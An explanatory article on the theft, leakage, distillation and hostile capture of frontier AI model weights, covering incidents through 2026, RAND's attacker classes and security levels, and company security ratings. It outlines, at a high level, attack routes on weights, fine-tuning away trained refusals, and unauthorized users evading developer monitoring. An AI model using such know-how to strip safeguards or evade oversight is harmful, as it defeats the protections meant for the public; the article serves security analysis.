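# Theft or hostile capture of advanced AI models as a catastrophic risk

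## What it means to steal or seize an advanced AI model

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from examples. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer keeps in files like any other data. Someone who copies the files has, in effect, copied the model. AI companies have always had a commercial reason to prevent that, but the newer worry is public safety. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, can write software, look for weaknesses in other people's computers and answer expert questions in biology. Most of the safeguards that keep it from helping with harmful tasks are not in the files, so someone who copies the model gets it without them.

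People who discuss this danger make the risk hard to judge by using "theft" for several different events and by often leaving out the steps between a theft and a disaster.

### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international scientific review of AI safety, report that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

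The final training run is the smaller part of the cost of developing an AI model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Developers also pay research staff, who made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model in an older breakdown by Epoch AI, while energy made up no more than 6%. Budgets have grown a great deal since. Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though not all of that was for training.

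A thief gets an advanced AI model without paying to develop it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, says a competitor could run a stolen copy, or train it further, at negligible extra cost. But the weights do not include the training data, the lessons from the developer's experiments or the know-how for building the next model. Even if the stolen model is the best in the world, it will remain so only until someone releases a better one.

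A model's weight files are large, but their size is not much of an obstacle to theft. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, saw some advantage for defenders in the size of frontier models, since a very large transfer is easier to notice or block. But a company that serves millions of customers keeps copies of the weights in many data centres, some of them on rented chips, and each copy needs guarding.

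### What a thief still needs

RAND lists only two further prerequisites for abusing a stolen model. One is inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model. The other is the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together. Many employees have to know the architecture, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

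Skilled staff probably belong on that list too. Spreading a model's trillions of numbers over many chips and getting sensible answers at a useful speed is hard engineering, and the thief may have to do it without the developer's software.

The computing power a thief needs depends on how they plan to use the model. Answering one person's questions costs very little. RAND's 2024 estimate was under half a cent for about 750 words. Running a model at scale takes serious hardware, even when anyone can download its weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* points out about the open-weight model Kimi K3. The most ambitious uses need far more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) imagines future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at once. A thief who wanted to run a stolen model on that scale would also need a data centre,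 and Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion.

A terrorist cell with the model file could get most of what it wants from a single running copy, while a major power could get much more, but only in proportion to the chips it has to run the model.

### Four events that go by one name

Weight theft is copying a model's weights without the owner's permission. The owner still has the model afterwards, and may not know that anyone else does.

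Stolen access means using a model without permission while its weights stay on the owner's computers. The intruder may use someone else's password or an account under a false name. This can do real damage, but usually the requests still pass through the owner's filters and logs, and the owner can end the access by closing the account.

Distillation is training one model on the answers of another, which copies part of its ability without copying its weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but rivals can also do it without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By Anthropic's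 account, the firms stole access to Claude in order to distill it, but did not take its weights. By September three US security agencies were blaming six China-based firms for large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Blocking accounts is not enough to prevent distillation, because a firm can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers that route much harder to block.

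Hostile capture is taking control of a model, or of the computers that run it, by force, by infiltration or from inside the organisation. Examples include soldiers occupying a data centre and an executive quietly using the company's best model for private ends. Unlike a thief, the captor may get the hardware along with the model, and the owner may lose both.

The confusion has an understandable source. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to get at a model's weights has distillation on it, and also bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. A security team does need to think about all of these at once. Anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophe has to pull them apart again, because a distilled imitation, a stolen password and an occupied data centre leave the attacker with very different powers. (A model that acts against its developer with no human thief behind it is a different danger, usually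 under the name "loss of control".)

### What stays behind when the weights leave

Developers use several safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are in the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Others run alongside the model, such as a separate Anthropic program that looks for answers bearing on biological weapons and blocks them. By Amodei's figures, that program accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running the service for some models. The developer can also keep logs, ban users and fix a flaw for everyone at once.

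A thief does not install the separate program. The developer cannot see any logs of the thief's use and has no account to close. The refusals trained into the weights remain, but the thief can remove them fairly easily by training the model a little more on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues cite many studies showing this on open-weight models. The thief can also search the copy at leisure for flaws that the original may share, including ways around the safeguards on the version that the developer still offers to the public.

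Once a model is on the open internet, its release cannot be undone. Hosting sites can take the file down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved it keeps it. For the same reason, RAND left published models out of its study, since guarding any particular copy is pointless once the weights are public.

Most of the evidence about what people do with model weights comes from open-weight models, but a stolen model would differ from these in ways that could make it more or less dangerous. A developer who plans to publish a model can prepare, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. A developer who relies on filters around a closed model may have skipped that step, which could make a stolen copy more dangerous. However, fewer people might have access to it than to a published model, because a thief, especially a government, may have strong reasons not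 to share it.

Hostile capture, unlike theft, does not require copying the model. An insider with enough authority can simply switch off the safeguards. If attackers occupy a data centre, outsiders have some chance of stopping it from running because it has a fixed location and needs electricity. They have no such chance with a stolen model file.

### Who would want one, and for what

Criminals would want money, and could sell the weights, demand a ransom from the company, or use the model for fraud and hacking without anyone being able to ban them from it. Rival firms would want to avoid the cost of research, and they have the staff and chips to exploit a copy. They also have something to lose if the theft is discovered, and researchers are working on methods to tell whether one model descends from another.

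States would want a frontier model for espionage, cyber operations and weapons research, or just to deny a competitor its lead. Many specialists rank this as the main problem. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what mattered most for AI security, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first for importance. (Several of the paper's writers work for companies that sell AI security services, as it discloses.)

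Terrorist groups would want help with weapons. They are also, on the whole, the outsiders least equipped to break into a well-defended company.

Insiders can belong to any of these groups. An employee may act out of greed or conviction, or because a foreign service has bribed them, blackmailed them or got them hired. RAND's experts disagreed on much else, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Company leaders are insiders too. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists AI companies among those who might abuse the technology to gain power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI industries, and undemocratic countries that host large data centres and could expropriate them. Including his own industry is not self-serving, but the order is one executive's judgement, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

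### Two kinds of harm

Amodei separates "misuse for destruction" from "misuse for seizing power", and the distinction is worth keeping because theft plays a different part in each.

In the first, a small group kills a very large number of people, most plausibly with a biological weapon. Amodei argues that people with the skill to make and release a plague rarely want to, since they usually have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. A capable model without safeguards would give that skill to people who do want to. The best objection, which Amodei raises himself, is that these people may still not try, because the work takes months, could infect them, and does not suit the fantasies of most violent individuals. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since a single exception would be enough for an attack.

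In the second, a state gains a decisive advantage over other countries, or uses AI to repress its own population through surveillance, propaganda and automated weapons. Amodei is more worried about this. Theft would not obviously give a state a decisive advantage over other countries, because the victim keeps the original model. The thief draws level at best, unless it has more chips or is willing to use the model in ways the victim is not. It might then pull ahead if each generation of AI helps to build the next. A state does not need a lead over other countries to repress its own population, because the population has no comparable AI to defend itself with.

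### From theft to catastrophe

For the small-group case, a theft ends in catastrophe only if all of the following happen:

1. Someone tries to steal or seize a frontier model.
2. The attempt succeeds.
3. Whoever ends up with the model can run it, with enough computing power and skill for the purpose.
4. That person or group wants to do harm on a huge scale.
5. They manage it, and would not have managed it without the model.

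The same actor is unlikely to carry out both the second and fourth steps. The actors most able to steal a frontier model are major states, which have little use for a plague that would also reach their own citizens. Most of those who might want one are poor at breaking into data centres. Both steps could still happen if the model leaked after the theft. A capable thief might publish or sell the weights, or lose them to someone else, and the model could then reach people who could not have stolen it themselves and may have no connection to the thief.

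People most often forget the fifth step. If the attacker could have used a textbook, a hired expert or a free model of equal ability, the theft made no difference. Its effect therefore depends on the lag, the time until an equally capable model is available to others without theft. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. If that holds, a stolen model gives a terrorist group a capability it couldn't get elsewhere for some months, after which anybody can download the equivalent. Those months could matter a lot if the newest models are the first to cross some dangerous threshold, and hardly at all otherwise.

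The last two steps are different for a state. A state may want only power, not mass death, so the theft matters if the model changes the state's position relative to its rivals or its own citizens. A few months can matter more in that contest than they do to a terrorist.

"Catastrophe" has no agreed size. Under California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole use a much higher threshold. For its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive within five years, which today would mean about 800 million deaths. Amodei's fear of a biological attack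 with casualties "potentially in the millions or more" falls between the two. An incident that just meets California's definition is far easier to cause than one that kills a tenth of humanity, so an estimate of the probability of "catastrophe" means little unless it specifies the definition used. Neither definition covers a dictatorship that an AI-equipped state makes permanent without killing many people, though that is also one of the outcomes at stake.

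## Thefts, leaks and unauthorized access so far

The public record is mostly about the first two of those steps, the attempt and its success. Outsiders have broken into AI companies several times, and people with legitimate copies of two models have leaked them. But nobody has publicly confirmed that a thief took the weights of a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no such case as of December 2025, and the incidents that came to light in 2026 don't include one either.

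### Two leaks by people who already had the files

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta sent the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a form of file sharing that needs no central server. Meta sent takedown requests to sites with copies, but by then far too many people had copies for the requests to contain the leak.

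Hobbyists got the smaller versions running on laptops within days of the leak. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that the model could help with fraud, malware and harassment, but nobody has traced a major harm to the leak. In July, less than five months after the leak, Meta itself published a better successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Whether LLaMA was a frontier model is debatable. Meta's researchers reported that the largest version was competitive with the best models Google had described in print. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, which it released less than two weeks after the leak.

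A second, smaller leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. The leak caused no known harm, and much of what it exposed was already public because Mistral had built the model on top of Llama 2.

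Neither leak required a break-in. Both became known because the leaker wanted other people to have the files, whereas a spy or a rival company would want to keep them secret.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding's case looks more like traditional industrial espionage, although he took plans for running AI models rather than a model itself. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, more than 1,000 of them by the 2025 indictment's count. The files described Google's own AI chips, the software they use to communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer.

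Prosecutors said in their original indictment that Ding got past Google's monitoring by pasting material into a notes app on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDFs. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Zhisuan told people that it had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to a company document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While Ding was in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Google became suspicious in December 2023, after Ding uploaded more files from China. He had begun uploading files about a year and a half earlier.

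In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the trade secret thefts, because he thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned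 his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Prosecutors described largely potential harm, an unfair advantage that the technology could have given Ding and his companies. The case is mixed evidence about weight theft. An employee of one of the world's most capable technology companies removed its secrets for a year without anyone noticing, but he took documents, and the terabytes of a frontier model would be harder to take unnoticed. The overturned convictions also show how hard it is to tie a theft to a government, even after investigators have caught the thief and searched his files.

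### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff and board. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken no customer data. *The New York Times* first reported the breach in July 2024.

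Two more recent break-ins were security tests. In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, found a flaw connected to Discourse, third-party forum software that OpenAI uses. With help from Claude, they got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and from there reached the company's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They reported the break-in, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and paid them $6,500. The code would have been useful to a real thief, since it may well have included the architecture needed to run a stolen model.

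The other test was at Anthropic, which disagrees with the testers about whether they stayed within the rules. Cathedral, a start-up that develops cyber operations for the US military and government, took part in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Its researchers tried for a few days without success. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, information on salaries and job offers, and some contact details of customers and partners.

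Anthropic confirmed the intrusion in October 2026 and said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

This was a test that got into sales, human resources and IT systems, though some headlines made it sound like an attack on Anthropic's AI. The agents succeeded in half a day, while people had spent a few days without success. That should worry defenders, because an attacker can buy the same kind of help. But a company's salary data and its model weights don't have the same protection, and nobody has said how far the agents were from the weights or whether they tried to reach them.

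### The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected companies and non-profits. Mozilla used it to find and fix more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private online forum started using the model without authorization.

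Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the access back to LiteLLM, a free software tool that hackers had compromised. A group called Lapsus$ used that compromise to get into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and around 4 terabytes of data went missing. The data showed how Anthropic had named and stored its earlier models. One member of the forum group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's systems. The group correctly guessed the new model's location from the old naming pattern.

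The group then used Mythos regularly, but only for simple tasks such as building websites. Its members reportedly avoided hacking-related tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. They still had access when Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they had proved this to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no breach outside the contractor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

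The group stole access to the model but not the weights themselves, which never left the computers the model ran on. No harm has come to light, but the evidence that the group behaved well is thin. It came from one person familiar with the matter and some documentation that Bloomberg saw.

The group had a first-rate hacking tool but used it to make websites, because they expected Anthropic to be watching. If they had had a copy of the weights, they would not have had that reason to hold back. However, Anthropic's monitoring seems not to have caught them. Anthropic said it was looking into "a report", which suggests that it learned of the group from the press.

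An enthusiast with a contractor's login and some leaked file names reached a model that its developer considered too dangerous to sell to the public, without needing the resources of a state. That is a poor sign for access controls, though controls on who can use a model are generally looser than controls on who can copy it.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

The largest numbers in the record come from distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the firms used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic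 released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, Anthropic published much larger figures. ThePrint reports the figures for Alibaba, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports those for Moonshot.

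| Firm accused by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek | announced 23 February | about 24,000 | over 16 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 3,500 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 | over 23 million |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They are also hard to reconcile, because the later count has far more exchanges from far fewer accounts. Perhaps the smaller number of accounts refers only to the busiest days, when traffic came close to 3 million exchanges.

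Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made accusations. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They described distillation as the core of the firms' strategy for developing AI, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

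China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. It argued that distillation is a normal technique across the industry, that American developers have disclosed using it on Chinese models, and that Washington was applying a double standard, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, according to its story in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't check that charge because Anthropic holds the logs.

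If the accusations are true, several well-funded firms badly want the capabilities of American models and will break rules to get them. This is much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than a theft of weights would be. The firms used paid accounts, so their success reveals little about whether they could defeat the security around the weights. They also obtained only answers. A model distilled from answers learns mainly what those answers demonstrate, while a stolen copy would contain everything the original had learned. Anthropic says the February campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Claude's safeguards were running the whole time, so the answers probably didn't include much about making weapons.

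It is also unclear how much distillation contributes. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Transformer article *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how much of the model's advanced ability came from copying and how much from its developers' ingenuity. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that his problem was a shortage of chips. He wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000.

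Anthropic sees more danger in distillation. It argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the copied capabilities spread beyond any government's control if the models' makers publish the weights. This is reasonable, but it matters for catastrophic risk only if the copied capabilities are the dangerous ones. Anthropic also cites distillation as a reason for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

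Stolen access is also less useful than stolen weights because it can expose users' queries to the model's developer, whereas a military running its own copy could keep them private. According to the September accusations, Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing their own customers' questions to Claude and training on the answers. One of those customers, whom Anthropic judged to be probably connected to the Chinese military, asked Moonshot's chatbot whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally, and the question ended up on an American company's servers.

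### What zero known thefts can rule out

A clean record is some evidence of safety, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose every leading developer has the same chance, p, of having its weights stolen in any given year. Five developers over the four years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 make 20 laboratory-years, and the chance that all 20 pass without a theft is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is 82% if p is 1%, about 50% if p is 3.4%, and 5% if p is 14%. By convention, statisticians stop treating a rate as compatible with the data when the chance falls to 5%.

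The record is consistent with any rate from nearly zero to about 14% a year per developer. The 14% is an upper limit, not an estimate. If five developers each faced that rate, the chance that at least one would lose its weights in a given year would be 53%.

All of this assumes that every theft becomes known. If half of them do, the chance of a known theft each year is p/2, so the upper limit on p doubles to about 28%. If a quarter do, the limit is 56%. If fewer than about one in seven do, 20 laboratory-years without a known theft can't rule out any rate, even a theft from every developer every year.

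The inputs to this calculation are also uncertain. Counting LLaMA as a stolen frontier model gives one theft in 20 laboratory-years, which raises the upper limit from 14% to 22% even if every theft becomes known. Developers also share suppliers. Mercor handled data from more than one AI company, and an attacker who gets in through a shared supplier could reach several developers at once. The five developers are therefore not fully independent, and their record provides less evidence than 20 independent laboratory-years would. The models of 2023 were much less useful to a spy or a criminal than those of 2026, so the early years are a weak guide to the risk now.

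### Why a state's theft might stay hidden

The share of thefts that would come to light therefore matters a great deal, and the known cases are not encouraging. Google took a year and a half to notice Ding's theft, OpenAI kept a 2023 intrusion into its systems from the public for over a year, and the Mythos group might have continued for much longer if nobody had talked to a reporter.

A theft by an intelligence service would attract less notice than any of these incidents. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft. A service that keeps its success secret can come back for the next model, and it has no need to publish or sell what it took. It can run the model on its own computers, where outsiders can't see the traffic. A victim that discovers the theft may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. A government that learns of the theft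 by spying on the thief will usually keep quiet too, to protect its source.

State hackers often go undetected for months or years. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program, and spent months inside the networks of US government agencies. The operation came to light that December because the hackers had also stolen from a security company, FireEye, which detected the theft. In February 2024 US agencies said that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Other operations may still be undiscovered. Security ratings in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describe OpenAI and Anthropic as still vulnerable to technically advanced states, which suggests that AI companies may not be much harder targets.

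The distillation campaigns are a reason to doubt that China's AI companies have already benefited from a theft on this scale. A firm with the weights of a current Claude model could collect its answers by running it on its own chips. It would have little need for thousands of fraudulent accounts, which cost money and can be traced and closed by Anthropic. Alibaba and Moonshot were apparently still collecting millions of Claude's answers in July 2026, so they probably did not have the weights. An intelligence service could still hold a copy that it has not shared with them.

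## Expert assessments of how well the models are guarded

Known incidents are almost no help in estimating the chance of a successful theft, so estimates rest mainly on the judgement of people who know how AI companies guard their models and how states break into computers. Most of these experts think the leading developers can keep out ordinary criminals but not a major power that targets a model. They disagree considerably about how hard it would be to keep a major power out.

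### How RAND built its scale

Nearly everyone in this debate uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry and two studied insider threats. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, and another four had worked at one. The panel therefore knew the systems well, but more than half its members worked or had worked for the kind of company whose security was in question.

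The researchers first sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the best-resourced states (OC5). The classes rank operations rather than organisations. A leading intelligence service can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but it commits its full resources to only a handful, which are classed as OC5.

The paper then lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, attacks specific to AI, unusual routes to data or networks, physical access, suppliers, and human intelligence (such as bribery and extortion). It includes an attack if there was evidence that someone had carried it out in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not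 public. The last criterion is reasonable because spies rarely disclose their operations, but outsiders cannot check those cases.

The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. They saw the tentative scores, objected to those they thought were wrong, and debated some of them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks. The researchers discarded any claim that a known case contradicted, and they describe the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages.

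The five security levels are based on these scores. Each defence belongs to the lowest level at which attackers could feasibly mount the attack it guards against. Eight of the 38 attacks scored above the minimum only for OC4 or OC5, the two strongest classes of attacker, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

### What a feasibility score means

Each score estimates the chance that a single operation could carry out one attack on an average technology company with only basic security. In a press release, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, where an amateur might have less than a 20% chance and the most capable state more than 80%. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

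A top score therefore does not mean that an attacker has an 80% chance of stealing a model. If a theft needed four independent steps and each worked 80% of the time, all four would work only 41% of the time. Frontier developers are also better defended than the average company the experts had in mind. But attackers can try again, and ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would produce at least one success 89% of the time. Converting RAND's scores into a yearly probability of theft would require knowing how often each kind of attacker tries.

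The experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3, the danger from insiders and the familiar kinds of computer attack. They also agreed that nobody really understood the attacks specific to AI. Their views varied more on what states can do, particularly through suppliers, physical access and human agents, which few people outside intelligence services have seen at first hand.

RAND suspects that its scores understate the threat from states. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that already has the staff and tools also pays little extra for one more operation, so estimates based on the cost of starting from scratch make an attack look harder than it is. Both points are plausible, though the experts can't show their evidence for the first.

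### What each level demands

| Level | Attackers it should hold against | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Standard commercial security products, updates and access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Best practice everywhere, weights only on servers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
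| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, eight independent layers |

At SL3, a company must assume that some attackers start with access it did not expect, perhaps because they work there. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code tries to break in and tests what a rogue employee could do.

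SL4 goes further because a state may have a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. At critical points, the company can't trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware. RAND wants developers to adopt confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it. The company also has to vet its investors, test the integrity of some employees and let its security team overrule people who want to release products faster.

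SL5 resembles the protection that the US government gives to Top Secret material. Hardware and software must come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier, and executives and staff who handle sensitive material get personal protection. Even then, RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, a weaker claim than the "likely" it uses for the lower levels.

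In 2024 RAND thought that companies could carry out its most urgent recommendations within a year. These included keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access to them. It judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of the work needed to reach it, such as rethinking how to build data centres, could take years, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. It is not clear that progress has been fast since then. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts for their priorities in 2026, two measures that RAND had called for in 2024 were still on the list. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

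Experts disagree about whether SL5 is the right target. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Current security is fairly reassuring on the first view, but on the second, companies could spend years and a great deal of money on isolation and still lose their weights to a state that made stealing them a top priority.

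### The ratings of December 2026

The companies' security was weak at first. In 2024 RAND found that none of its urgent recommendations was in wide use. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, talked to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers, and told The Washington Times (2024) that some assessments of security issues were "totally untethered to reality". To protect its sources, Gladstone would not say which company had which problem.

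On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. Two people familiar with the matter described the ratings to the newspaper, and Reuters could not verify the account, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She is not wholly independent of RAND, which thanks her among the experts who contributed to its 2024 study.

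Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Protothema reported. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security issue that government and industry should handle together. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. ynet points out that the *Financial Times* reported no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

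RAND warns that deciding which level a real system meets is difficult and even controversial. Its experts disagreed about whether the SL3 requirements should be a little stricter or a little looser, and a rating of "just below SL3" is within the range of that disagreement. But even a small shortfall matters here, because SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees. A company that falls short of it can't assume that only states can steal its models.

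The gap between SL3 security and what a state can do is a separate problem. On that point, the rating is consistent with what Anthropic says about its own security.

### Anthropic's admission

Anthropic measures its security on its own scale of AI Safety Levels and currently applies the third, ASL-3, which is a different standard from SL3. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the details. ASL-3 is meant to hold against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, is yet secure against those two groups.

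A company's admission that it can't keep a state out is better evidence than the anonymous ratings, because the company has little to gain from telling customers and foreign spies. The admission also helps explain how Anthropic could fall slightly short of SL3, which covers insiders.

Anthropic lists ten protections for its weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful accounts. It attached caveats to six of them, but removed the caveats from the public version without indicating which six protections they applied to. That may be sensible, since a published list of weaknesses would help thieves, but it leaves the public unable to judge how well the weights are protected.

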